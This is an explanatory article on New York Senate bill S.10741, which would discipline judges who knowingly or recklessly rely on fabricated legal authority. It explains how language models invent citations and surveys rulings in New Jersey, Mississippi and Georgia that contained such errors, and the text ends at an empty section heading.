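# New York Senate bill S.10741 on fabricated legal authority in judges' rulings

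## What is S.10741, and what background does it need?

S.10741 is a New York State Senate bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly base a ruling on legal authority that does not exist or that the ruling seriously misdescribes. Legal authority means any source of law a ruling relies on, such as a statute, a regulation or an earlier court decision. Senator Michelle Hinchey, a Democrat from Kingston, introduced the bill on November 16, 2026, and the Senate listed it in its Rules Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026). It has not become law. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which investigates complaints against New York's judges and would have to enforce the rule, was still reviewing the text a week after the bill's introduction and had no comment, according to the Queens Daily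 Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

The bill responds to a problem that has become familiar since chatbots came into general use, in which an AI system supplies a realistic citation to a court decision that does not exist. Lawyers have been filing such citations since at least 2023, and more recently a few judges have signed rulings that contain them. The Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that a judge's use of AI would not by itself be misconduct, although its headline suggests a ban on the technology.

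Hinchey presents the bill as preventive. In the justification that accompanies it, she wrote that New York "should not wait for comparable judicial failures" and that a clear rule adopted now would still allow lawful and responsible uses of AI. The failures she has in mind happened elsewhere, chiefly in the chambers of federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey. She told the Queens Daily Eagle that judges' decisions directly affect people's freedom and rights, so their work has to rest on real case law and facts. She also described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States and said it would hold judges accountable for the harm they cause by relying on AI.

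She does not point to a New York judge who has done this. Reuters identified at least three American cases in which judges acknowledged AI-fabricated material in their rulings, and Bot Mutiny, which repeats the figure, notes that it is national. Three cases are a small basis for a new category of misconduct. The count is also a minimum, because it includes a case only after someone has looked up a citation, found nothing and got the judge to admit it, and nobody checks every citation in every ruling. New York's own evidence so far concerns papers filed by lawyers and litigants, which are one source of judges' citations.

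### From introduction to law

Except for the governor's budget, only legislators and standing committees can introduce a bill in New York. According to the New York State Senate's guide to the process, a new Senate bill goes first to the Introduction and Revision Office, where staff examine and correct it, number it, send it to a committee and enter it in the Senate's database. S.10741 has completed these steps but has not advanced beyond them.

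The committee must next send the bill to the full Senate. A bill normally waits three days before a vote, unless the governor issues a "message of necessity" explaining why the vote cannot wait. The Assembly, the legislature's other house, must also pass the bill with identical wording. If the two houses have different versions, their leaders must produce a single version for both to vote on, according to City & State New York's *How does New York's Legislature work?* (2020).

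The bill then goes to the governor, who has 10 days to sign or veto it, according to *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2025), a guide from the trade association Big I New York. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law if the legislature is in session and fails if it has adjourned. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. The governor may also negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that both sides agree to make after the governor signs. That negotiation could matter as much as anything that happens in committee, because the bill's effect depends on a handful of definitions.

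The legislative calendar is a more immediate obstacle. New York's legislative terms last two years, starting in January of an odd-numbered year, and each has two sessions that run from roughly January through June, according to the New York City Bar Association's glossary, *New York State Legislative Process*. Hinchey introduced S.10741 in the middle of November of the term's second year, months after the session usually ends and about six weeks before the end of the term. Under the New York State Senate's *Reintroduction* rule, a bill still in committee at the end of the first year automatically carries over into the second, but no bill carries over into the next term. Unless the legislature returns and passes it in December, which nobody appears to expect, S.10741 will lapse with the 2025–2026 term.

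Hinchey told the Queens Daily Eagle that she will push for passage in the 2027 session. She will have to reintroduce the bill, and it will get a new number. Sponsors routinely do this, according to the New York City Bar Association, and Hinchey won re-election in November. A reader who looks up S.10741 next spring will find a dead bill. Hinchey can also change the wording in the new version without a formal amendment, so the Senate may vote on definitions that differ from the current ones.

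As of early December 2026, the bill appears to have no counterpart in the Assembly, and the press coverage names no Assembly sponsor. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany calculated in *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) that governors signed only 11 percent of the bills introduced in the 2023–2024 session. It also found that about half of all bills appear in only one house and so have no chance of enactment. The missing counterpart is still weak evidence about this bill's prospects, because Hinchey filed it when neither house was in regular session and has to start over in January anyway. A better sign will be whether an Assembly member takes up the new version.

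### Opinions, orders and the authority they cite

Judges issue their decisions in several kinds of writing. An order is the operative part, which directs, for example, that a tenant may stay in an apartment, that a party hand over documents, or that a lawsuit end. An opinion gives the judge's reasons. New York trial judges often combine the two in a "decision and order", but a scheduling order may be two lines long and give no reasons. S.10741 uses the term "adjudicative writing" for the official writings in which a judge decides something.

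Judges cite sources in their opinions because they are supposed to apply existing law. Some of that law is in statutes and regulations, and much of the rest is in earlier decisions, which courts treat as precedent. The state's main trial court, which is called the Supreme Court, must follow the Appellate Division, and both must follow the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court. When a judge writes that a landlord must give a certain kind of notice, the citation tells the parties where the rule comes from. The losing side can look it up, see whether it fits, and argue on appeal that the judge misread it. A citation to a source that doesn't exist removes that check. The losing side is then bound by a rule that no legislature enacted and no court announced, and its lawyer can't argue that the precedent involved different facts, because there was no such case.

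Invented cases in rulings also matter because they can affect other lawsuits. An invented case in a lawyer's brief stays in the file of one lawsuit, but if one appears in a published opinion, later lawyers can cite that opinion, which is real, for a proposition that came from the invented case.

### How a model comes to cite a case that no court decided

The problem first drew wide attention among lawyers with *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in federal court in Manhattan. The plaintiff's lawyer asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and filed six that did not exist. When neither his opponents nor the court could find them, he filed copies of the supposed decisions, which were also fabricated. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 sanction on the lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to each real judge named on the bogus opinions (Paykin,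 2026, *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*).

A language model could invent six convincing cases because it works by generating likely text, and legal citations have a very regular form. The model is a program trained on a very large quantity of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, it computes which short pieces of text are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to what is already there, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The citation to Castel's own ruling, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023), consists of the parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of books that prints the decision, a page number, the court and the year. A model that has processed many such citations can produce another with every part in its proper place, even if the case doesn't exist.

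For a famous case, the most likely string is usually the true one because it appeared many times in the training text. On an obscure point, there may be no true string to reproduce, but some combination of names and numbers will still be more likely than the others, and the model outputs that one. No step in the procedure checks what is on page 443 of volume 678. The question also steers the model toward the answer the user wants. If someone asks for a case holding that a deadline stops running during a bankruptcy, the most fitting continuation is a case that holds exactly that. Fabricated cases therefore tend to be on point, sometimes more so than any real case. On request, the model will produce a summary, a quotation or a full opinion in the same way.

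Computer scientists use the term "hallucination" for false content of this kind, which a model presents as fact. The NY Daily Record (2026) quotes a passage in which Florida's Supreme Court counted "hallucinated" authorities among the AI-generated content that "appears plausible but is in fact inaccurate". Much of the damage comes from that plausibility. Readers have learned to treat precision as a mark of care, because a human researcher who gives an exact page number has normally seen the page, but a model can easily produce one without a source.

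Many current systems search a database before they answer, which makes them less likely to invent a case. But the model still writes the description of what the case held, which can be wrong even when the case is real.

The fabrication can be an invented case, an invented quotation from a real case, or a false description of what a real case held. In the third form, any quoted words may be accurate, but the court did not hold what the writer says it held. For example, a brief that cited *Mata* as forbidding lawyers to use AI would misdescribe a real ruling, even with the correct volume and page, because Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper in a lawyer's using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

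These forms differ in how hard they are to detect. Anyone with access to a legal database can expose an invented case in a minute by searching for it. Exposing an invented quotation requires opening the decision and looking for the words. Detecting a misdescription requires reading and understanding the decision, and even then there may be room for dispute, because lawyers disagree in good faith about what cases stand for. The bill's exception for good-faith interpretation will therefore matter a great deal when a judge is accused of misdescribing a case, though inventing one has no honest defense on the merits.

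The forms often occur together. In a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, a judge ordered lawyers to appear on December 22, 2025 and explain why they should not be sanctioned. Their motion papers allegedly contained inaccurate or nonexistent citations and quotations, and cited cases that did not support the propositions advanced.

### Four ways into a ruling

The citations in a judge's signed ruling can come from the judge's own research, the judge's staff, a party's brief, or a draft of the ruling that a party's lawyer wrote.

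A judge who asks a chatbot for cases and copies the answer into an opinion takes the same risk as the lawyer in *Mata*, except that no opponent reads the draft before it takes effect. In a Northwestern University survey of federal judges released in March 2026, more than 60 percent of respondents reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and around 22 percent did so weekly or daily, the Queens Daily Eagle reports. The survey covers only federal judges who chose to answer, and "judicial work" may include summarizing long transcripts as well as searching for precedent, so the figures show that the tools are available to judges but not that judges rely on them for legal authority. Gerald Lebovits, a judge who writes on legal research, is hopeful about the technology. In *AI and the Courts* (2026), he likens generative AI to online legal research decades ago, as a favorite target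 of critics that could nonetheless revolutionize legal work. New York's court system is more cautious. It set rules for judges and court employees in October 2025, and its interim policy includes a warning that generative AI can produce "inaccurate, wholly fabricated, or biased outputs", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025).

A judge's chambers staff (law clerks, secretaries and interns) do much of the research and drafting in a courthouse. Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, attributed the fabricated case law in one of his rulings to a law school intern who had used ChatGPT without authorization or disclosure. When this happens, the judge may not know that anyone used AI. Delegation is ordinary and, given the number of cases, probably unavoidable, but it means that the judge who signs a ruling has often not seen the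 search that produced a citation. Whether signing without checking amounts to recklessness is one of the harder questions the bill raises.

The largest known source of fabricated legal authority in New York is the parties' briefs, the written arguments in which each side tells the judge what the law is. In the year to February 2026, judges in at least 13 New York State cases issued sanctions or warnings over false citations, quotations and other false information in court filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Six of those cases involved people representing themselves, though not all of them admitted to using AI. Lawyers have done no better, and some have continued after a warning. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the *Flycatcher* case, in which counsel had been ordered to explain earlier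 false citations but submitted more, then argued in defense that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. The court struck the papers and entered a default judgment, so the client lost the lawsuit.

Those are only the cases in which somebody noticed a false citation. The opposing side has a reason to check, because it gains by exposing a false citation, and the judge's staff may check as well. This safeguard is weakest when the opposing side has no lawyer, has not appeared, or is too busy to read every case cited in a long brief. If a false citation gets through, a judge who finds the argument persuasive may repeat both the argument and the citation in the opinion, even if nobody in chambers has used an AI tool.

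The last route is the proposed order, a draft ruling that a party's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. A New York judge who has decided a motion may end the decision with "settle order" or "submit order", which direct a party to draft the order. Normally, "settle" means that the other side gets notice of the draft, and "submit" means that it does not. Most such drafts are short and cite little, but some contain findings and legal reasoning. When a judge signs one of these, the lawyer's citations become the court's, without the rewriting that might lead a clerk to read the cases. According to the Post Journal, S.10741 would apply to a judge who "includes, relies on or adopts" fabricated authority, and "adopts" fits a signed proposed order most closely.

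## What exactly would the bill prohibit?

S.10741 would add a section to the Judiciary Law, the statute that organizes New York's courts and governs the Commission on Judicial Conduct. Two accounts describe the new section in detail. The Post Journal gives its operative words, its exclusions and the factors the Commission would have to weigh. Bot Mutiny, a small blog that lists the official bill text among its sources, gives more of the definitions and consequences. The accounts agree on the core of the rule, but their wording differs slightly in several places, and some of those differences would affect how cases are decided.

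Put together, the accounts describe a rule with five parts. A judge commits misconduct if

1. in an adjudicative writing
2. the judge includes, relies on or adopts
3. fabricated legal authority
4. that is material,
5. and does so knowingly or recklessly.

The Commission would have to establish all five. None of them mentions AI, which comes into the reported provisions only through an exclusion.

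### Judges and their writings

Neither account includes a definition of "judge" from the bill. Unless the bill has its own definition, in practice it would apply only to judges within the Commission's jurisdiction. That jurisdiction covers the judges and justices of the Unified Court System, from the Court of Appeals to part-time town and village justices, many of whom are not lawyers.

The bill does not cover federal judges, whom a state cannot discipline, so it would not have applied to Judge Neals of New Jersey even if he had sat in Manhattan. It also excludes administrative law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies, and the housing judges of the New York City Civil Court. Bot Mutiny uses a rent dispute to show what is at stake for ordinary people, but a New York City tenant facing eviction will usually appear before a housing judge, who does not answer to the Commission.

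The rule would apply to judges, not chambers staff. An intern who pastes a chatbot's answer into a draft would commit no misconduct under the new section, though the court system might still take action as the intern's employer. The judge who signs the draft would be answerable, but apparently only if the judge acted knowingly or recklessly.

The Post Journal uses the bill's term "adjudicative writing" without defining it, and Bot Mutiny paraphrases it as an official writing. The term plainly covers opinions and orders but excludes speeches and law review articles, in which a judge decides nothing. Spoken rulings are less clear. New York trial judges often decide a motion aloud from the bench, and the court reporter's transcript can serve as the order once the judge signs it. If the judge cites an invented case in such a ruling, the signed transcript is presumably an adjudicative writing,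 but an unsigned one may not be. Written jury instructions are also unclear, because they state the law to the jurors but don't decide the case.

### What counts as fabricated legal authority

The Queens Daily Eagle describes fabricated legal authority as statutes or case law that don't exist. The blog Bot Mutiny gives a wider definition that also covers invented quotations and serious misrepresentations of real sources. If the blog is right, much of the coverage understates how much the bill would prohibit.

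The wider definition suits AI tools that search a legal database before answering, because the error they still tend to make is misdescribing sources. A bill limited to nonexistent sources would mostly address the mistake lawyers were making in 2023. However, the wider definition would make the rule less certain, because the Commission would have to decide whether a description written by a judge, who reads cases professionally, is false enough to count.

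The definition of fabricated legal authority does not cover false statements about the lawsuit itself. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law limiting the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion principles in schools. The Washington Times (2025) reports that his opinion cited fabricated text of the state law and litigants who were not parties to the case. The Queens Daily Eagle adds that the order contained allegations missing from the original complaint. If a New York judge had signed the same order, the altered wording of the statute would be fabricated legal authority, but the wrong names and invented allegations would not, because they do not concern a source of law.

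The reported definition covers only fabricated law, so the bill would also not apply to a judge who has an AI tool summarize a long trial transcript and then copies into the ruling a sentence of testimony that no witness gave. An invented admission on the witness stand could easily harm a party more than an invented precedent. Hinchey has said that judges' work must rest on real facts as well as real case law. She could cover such cases by adding a few words about fabricated evidence when she reintroduces the bill.

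### How much a false citation must matter

According to Bot Mutiny, the bill prohibits the use of fabricated authority only when it is *material*, meaning capable of affecting the legal analysis, the outcome, or a party's substantial rights. The Post Journal's version of the operative sentence lacks the word "material" but lists immaterial errors among the exclusions, which has nearly the same effect.

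This definition is broad for two reasons. First, the false authority need only be capable of having an effect, so the Commission would not have to prove that the judge would otherwise have ruled differently. Second, the three alternatives are not equally demanding. An effect on the outcome or on someone's substantial rights is serious, but almost any citation could affect the legal analysis, because judges cite authority to support their analysis.

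A judge might write that a landlord must give a certain kind of notice and cite four cases for it, three real and one invented. On a lenient reading, the invented case is immaterial because the rule and the result stand without it. On a strict reading, it is material because a fourth precedent makes the rule look better established than it is, and a later court might look only at that case. The lenient reading seems more natural for a disciplinary rule. A drafter could ensure that reading by requiring that the false authority support a point on which the ruling depends.

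### "Includes, relies on or adopts"

The Post Journal describes the prohibition with three verbs joined by "or", so any one is enough for a violation. "Includes" is the easiest to prove, because the Commission would only need to find the false authority in the ruling, not show that it persuaded the judge.

"Relies on" covers a ruling in which the judge applies a rule from a party's brief but leaves out the fabricated citation that came with it. "Includes" alone would miss that ruling because it names no false source. Reliance would be difficult to prove unless the judge admitted it or the ruling tracked the brief closely.

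Besides signed proposed orders, "adopts" could cover a one-line order that grants a motion "for the reasons stated in" the winning side's papers. The judge would then be responsible for citations that appear nowhere in the judge's own text. That is a heavy responsibility for using a very common time-saver, but a judge who has made an argument part of the ruling can't easily disown its sources.

Read literally, "includes" also covers a judge who names fabricated cases in order to punish the lawyer who cited them. Judges normally name the cases in such rulings, as Judge Castel did in *Mata v. Avianca*. A New York judge who did the same would be knowingly including fabricated authority in an adjudicative writing and giving it decisive weight, since the penalty depends on it. None of the reported exclusions covers this situation. It is hard to imagine the Commission bringing such a charge, and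 "legal authority" can be read to mean only sources the judge offers as law. Still, the bill could be worded "as authority" to remove the doubt.

### What the judge must know

The Post Journal describes the required state of mind in two ways. Early in the article, it reports that Hinchey would make "knowledgeable use or reckless use of AI" by judges professional misconduct. A later, more precise sentence applies "knowingly or recklessly" to including, relying on or adopting fabricated authority.

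The two versions differ on whether the bill bans AI. Under the early version, a judge who deliberately uses ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph has knowingly used AI and so committed misconduct. Under the later version, the judge must know that the authority is false or disregard a serious risk that it is. The later version must be the right one because the early version would contradict the exclusion for AI use, and because Bot Mutiny also ties knowledge and recklessness to the false source rather than the software.

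Neither account defines "recklessly". In ordinary legal usage it means consciously disregarding a serious risk, which is more than carelessness. A judge who had good reason to believe, wrongly, that a law clerk had checked every citation would be careless at most. The bill is therefore narrower than the Queens Daily Eagle suggests in one sentence, where the presence of fabricated authority in an order would itself be misconduct. The same article later explains that the Commission would determine the judge's culpability.

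### The exclusions

In the Post Journal's account, the exclusion covers only AI use "by itself." A judge could use AI for research or drafting without violating the new section, but the Commission could still treat the way the judge used it as evidence. The exclusion would not protect a judge who asks a chatbot for precedents and signs the result without opening any of them, because the charge would concern the false precedents and the failure to check them.

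The bill would also excuse errors that come solely from good-faith interpretation, but the two accounts describe this exclusion differently. The Post Journal writes of "good-faith interpretation", while Bot Mutiny limits it to good-faith interpretations of *unsettled* law. The difference would matter if a judge honestly read a well-established precedent in a way that almost no other lawyer would accept. The exclusion would apply under the newspaper's wording, and the complaint should end quickly, but it would not apply under the blog's because the law was settled. The judge would then have to argue that a strained reading is not a false description, or that an honest mistake is not a reckless one. The judge would probably win, but perhaps only after an investigation. Losing parties often believe that the judge got a precedent wrong, so the word "unsettled" could affect more complaints than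 anything in the bill about AI.

The bill also excludes immaterial typographic or clerical errors. If a judge cited *Mata* to volume 687 instead of 678, the case would not appear at the cited location, but it is real and a reader could still find it by name.

The word "immaterial" keeps this exclusion narrow. Wingate at first described the faults in his order as "clerical errors", The Washington Times reports. A New York judge who did the same would also have to show that the faults were immaterial, which would be nearly impossible if the order misquoted the statute it blocked.

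The last exclusion in the Post Journal's account covers other immaterial errors that a judge can correct quickly without adverse consequences. If the bill prohibits only material fabrications, it already leaves out immaterial errors, whether or not anyone can correct them quickly. But a court would normally try to give the extra conditions some effect, and might conclude that an immaterial error with lasting consequences is not excused. Such an error is hard to imagine, since an error that harms a party's substantial rights is material by definition. The sponsor would do better to drop the conditions from this exclusion, since prompt correction is already in the list of factors.

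### What the Commission would have to weigh

The Post Journal reports that the bill would require the Commission to consider

- how many authorities were fabricated and how material they were;
- whether the errors affected the disposition of the case, meaning its result;
- the verification procedures that applied, or the training that the judge had received;
- whether the judge repeated the error or promptly corrected it.

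The newspaper does not report whether any of these factors counts for more than the others, or whether they bear on guilt, the penalty, or both. The effect on the result bears mainly on the penalty. A false citation only has to be capable of affecting the result to fall under the rule, and the Commission would then ask whether it did. If a judge dismissed a lawsuit on two independent grounds and cited an invented case for one of them, the ruling could violate the rule but call for a light sanction, because the other ground was enough to end the case.

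Verification and training also bear on guilt, because they help show what the judge knew. A judge who has taken a course on AI has learned that chatbots invent cases, and will find it harder to explain why nobody in chambers checked whether a cited case existed. But if the judge followed a sensible checking procedure, that is good evidence of care, even if the procedure failed. The court system already requires its employees to complete an initial training course before they use its AI tools, according to the Queens Daily Eagle, so the Commission could expect most judges who use those tools to have had some warning.

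The factor for prompt correction gives a judge who discovers a false citation a reason to withdraw the ruling openly. Without it, a judge who fears discipline might replace the ruling without explanation, and other lawyers might keep citing the first version.

### Consequences and effective date

The bill sets no fixed penalty. The Commission could impose sanctions under its existing constitutional authority, according to Bot Mutiny, and the Queens Daily Eagle reports that the punishment would depend on the case. A finding of misconduct would not reverse the ruling, so a party who lost because of an invented precedent would still have to seek relief from a court.

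The Commission could also send a finding of misconduct to the Assembly for consideration of impeachment. Bot Mutiny, the only one of these accounts to mention the provision, points out that a referral would not remove a judge by itself. Under New York's constitution, the Assembly can impeach by a majority vote of all its members. The senators and the judges of the Court of Appeals then try the case together, and conviction requires two-thirds of those present. The Assembly can already impeach without a referral, so the provision would add a formal record and some political pressure but no new power. Impeachment also seems out of proportion to most of the conduct the bill covers. The Assembly would probably not impeach a judge over a reckless citation unless the judge had done it repeatedly or had also angered legislators in some other way.

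Bot Mutiny gives no effective date for the bill. New York laws that name no date generally take effect on the twentieth day after they become law. Courts ordinarily presume that a new standard of conduct applies only to later acts, so a judge who signed a ruling with an invented case before that day would have a strong argument that the new section did not cover it. A longer delay would make sense, since judges would be expected to have procedures for checking citations.

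### A rule about the ruling, not the software

Another New York bill, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal's S.2698, would regulate the use of software. Introduced in January 2025, it would require certification of court filings produced with generative AI. According to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*, it would also require an appellant, the party who brings an appeal, to disclose the use of generative AI in drafting the brief and to certify that a human had reviewed and verified the content. An appellant's lawyer would have to disclose using a chatbot even if every citation was correct, while a lawyer who made up a case without AI would have no duty under the bill.

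S.10741 would instead apply only if the finished ruling has a defect. The state courts' advisory committee on AI recommended a similar approach for lawyers in a January 2026 report. It rejected both a ban and a disclosure requirement, and proposed that a lawyer's signature certify that a paper "does not contain any false or fictitious material", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026). That wording doesn't require knowledge or recklessness, so on its face it is stricter with lawyers than Hinchey's bill would be with judges.

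A test based on the defect is also easier to apply. Software companies now build AI into word processors and legal databases, so a judge may not know whether a suggested citation came from a language model or an ordinary search. The Commission would have to establish that the authority was false and material, and what the judge knew about it, but not whether AI produced it.

The bill would therefore also cover fabrications made without AI. A judge might cite a case from memory that turns out not to exist, or copy a false quotation from an old brief, and would be liable if the failure to check was reckless. The clearest violation would be deliberately misdescribing a real precedent to justify a result, which requires no technology. Courts start with the words of a statute, and the reported words are general. The exclusion for AI use doesn't limit them to fabrications made with AI. A judge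 charged in such a case might still argue that Hinchey wrote the bill with AI in mind, as her justification and public statements show.

A judge could have a model write the entire first draft of an opinion, then check every source, correct the errors and sign it without violating S.10741, although the court system's own policy might limit the choice of tool. The Post Journal's headline, "New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions", is therefore misleading, and the article itself contradicts it. The photo caption goes further by wrongly suggesting that judges could not use AI to draft opinions. Reuters' headline, "New York bill would punish judges who misuse AI", is more accurate but leaves out judges who use no AI. Hinchey's own description of the bill, as a way to hold judges accountable for harm from relying on AI, is also too narrow, because by the accounts of its text a violation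 requires neither AI nor actual harm.

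## Which judges have issued rulings with fabricated material?

At least six American rulings, none of them from New York, are known to have contained fabricated material. Two came from federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, whose staff had used AI. Three came from trial courts in Georgia, where in each case the judge signed an order drafted by a lawyer for one of the parties. The sixth came from a judge in Oklahoma, about whom very little is public.

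### New Jersey: the CorMedix opinion

*In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* is a class action by investors in a drug company. According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, they allege that its directors and officers misled them in press releases, earnings calls and regulatory filings while the company sought federal approval for a remedy for catheter-related infections. The defendants moved to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that the complaint, even if true, stated no valid claim. Judge Julien Xavier Neals denied the motion on June 30, 2025.

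Grassley (2025), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, set out the errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion contained two quotations attributed to the defendants that do not appear in the sources it cited, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also contained quotations attributed to court decisions that do not include them. It gave the wrong outcome for some cases, stating that a judge had denied a motion to dismiss when the judge had granted it.

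None of the errors on this list is an invented case, although press accounts of the New York bill refer to "fabricated case law" in the opinion. Each wrong outcome made it look as if another judge had let a lawsuit go ahead, which is what Neals was deciding to do. The made-up statements attributed to the defendants may have been more serious, since a securities fraud suit depends on what the company told investors, but S.10741 would not cover them.

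Neals (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's central agency. He blamed a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research, which both his chambers and the intern's law school prohibited. Neals had announced his chambers' rule only orally. An early draft was then entered on the docket, the court's public record of the case, before staff had put it through the usual levels of review, which include citation-checking software. Neals called the release "human error" but did not explain who had filed the draft or whether he had read it.

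The company's lawyers found the mistakes. On July 22, Andrew Lichtman of the firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher wrote to the court about a "series of errors" and did not mention AI, Law360 reports. The opinion had stood for 22 days by then. Neals had the clerk remove it from the docket the next day, and on August 19 he issued a new opinion that again denied the motion. The second denial is some evidence that the false material had not decided the matter, but it is not strong, because Neals was reconsidering his own conclusion.

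The August opinion does mention the withdrawn one, contrary to Grassley's complaint. Neals pointed to a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not mention false quotations, so someone who reads only the final opinion will not learn what was wrong with the first. Neals has since put in writing his ban on generative AI and strengthened his review procedure. He also took action over the intern's conduct but did not disclose what action.

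### Mississippi: the order on diversity programs

The Jackson Federation of Teachers and others sued Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, and other defendants over a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which paused enforcement of the law until a fuller hearing.

Besides the misquoted statute and the wrong parties, the order referred to declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) by four people who had nothing to do with the case, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site. It also contained statements that the court's record did not support.

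Wingate (2025) explained in his letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the public docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft reached the docket without the usual review. By this account, the clerk had not asked the tool for precedents. That is consistent with the errors, which, apart from the one about the statute, concern the people and facts of the lawsuit. The tool fabricated witnesses even though it was being used to summarize papers already on file, which may seem safer than using AI for legal research.

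The defendants filed a motion to clarify or correct the order, which the plaintiffs did not oppose. On July 23 Wingate granted it, replaced the order and removed the original from public view. Fitch also asked the judge to explain publicly what had gone wrong, and attached a copy of the first order to her filing so that it would stay on the docket, The Washington Times reported. In an August 1 order, Wingate called the errors "clerical", and Reuters reported three days later that he would not explain them.

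In October he wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, as opposed to an error in the core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment. That stretches the term. A clerical error is normally a slip in copying or recording, and the case file contained nothing from which anyone could have miscopied the four declarations.

Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it comes to him, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases is a good safeguard against invented ones, because nobody can print a decision that does not exist. But most of the reported errors in the July 20 order were not about cases, so printing would have done little to prevent them, and the second clerk's review is the more relevant change. The Washington Times also reported that Wingate's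 office had no rules about generative AI, but the sentence in his letter is about litigants' use of it. He did not mention whether his clerks had any rules.

### Grassley's inquiry

Neither judge publicly confirmed that AI was involved until after Senator Grassley wrote to them on October 6, 2025. Wingate's admission followed months of speculation, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). In Neals's case, Reuters had already quoted an anonymous source about a "temporary assistant" who used an AI platform. Grassley asked Neals eight questions, including which tools the staff had used, what checks people had made before the ruling came out, and why the original was missing from the public record. The judges replied through the Administrative Office, and Grassley released their letters on October 23, according to Reuters'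 *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025).

The judges' replies establish that staff used AI and which products they used, but they are less satisfying on how the drafts were issued without review. Grassley had asked Neals for the cause of each misstatement, and Neals gave one explanation for all of them. The two letters, dated a day apart, also share several nearly identical sentences, including one saying that the draft "should have never been docketed". It seems likely that they were partly drafted together, which doesn't make the accounts untrue but means they should not count as independent. If both accounts are accurate, the same unusual accident happened in two courthouses within three weeks, and both times the draft that escaped review contained AI errors. The letters don't show whether the review was as thorough in practice as the judges describe.

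It is also unclear how much the judges had seen. In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, a Senate Judiciary Committee statement on his later floor speech, Grassley's office described the orders as ones "that the judges approved". Neither judge wrote whether he had read the draft before it was docketed, and a test of recklessness would depend on that.

### Georgia: three orders that lawyers drafted

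A Georgia trial judge relied on two cases that do not exist in an order refusing to reopen the divorce of Nimat Shahid and Sufyan Esaam. The couple separated in July 2021, and Shahid says she then moved to Texas. Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. He notified her by publication, which the law allows in place of personal delivery when a diligent search has failed to find the person. The court granted the divorce in July 2022. Shahid petitioned to reopen the case in October 2023, arguing that Esaam had not made a diligent search.

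Watkins (2025) wrote in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia Court of Appeals decision, that the order appeared to be the work of Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch. Lynch had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's petition. The appeals court made no finding about who, or what, had put them in the order, because it does not decide disputed facts. It could also only speculate that Lynch's appeal brief was the work of AI.

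Shahid pointed out the false cases in her appeal. Lynch did not answer the point. She filed a brief with 15 case citations, 11 of them fictitious or irrelevant, and used one of the fictitious cases to support a request for attorney's fees. On June 30, 2025, the day Neals's faulty opinion appeared, the Court of Appeals threw out the trial judge's order and directed the lower court to hold a new hearing. It also fined Lynch, the lawyer, $2,500, which was the maximum and the only penalty in the case.

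The next Georgia case, *Payne v. State*, was an appeal from a murder conviction after the trial judge denied the defendant a new trial. At oral argument, Chief Justice Nels Peterson of the Georgia Supreme Court told the State's lawyer that the judge's order cited at least five cases that do not exist. At least five more citations did not support the points they were cited for, and three quotations were invented (Volokh, 2026, *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order*). The prosecutor replied that the order was a revised version of the draft she had first submitted. Her reply left open who had added the false material, but on May 5, 2026 the court sanctioned the lawyer who had prepared the order. It also sent the case back for a new order without the false citations and urged trial judges to review carefully what lawyers give them.

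Five weeks later the Court of Appeals dealt with another such case. The plaintiffs' lawyer had written an order that applied federal law on motions to dismiss in a state court, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one hallucinated case. EDRM, a legal-technology organization, reports in *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) that the judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had not identified any of these errors. Someone who knew Georgia law would have had reason to distrust the draft even without checking the citations.

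Georgia had three such orders in a year, which could mean that its judges sign lawyers' drafts unusually often, or just that its appellate judges have begun to look for fabricated material. In one respect, the Georgia cases are more relevant to New York than the federal cases Hinchey mainly has in mind, because New York judges also sign proposed orders. An AI policy for court staff would not have prevented any of the three Georgia orders.

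### Oklahoma and New York

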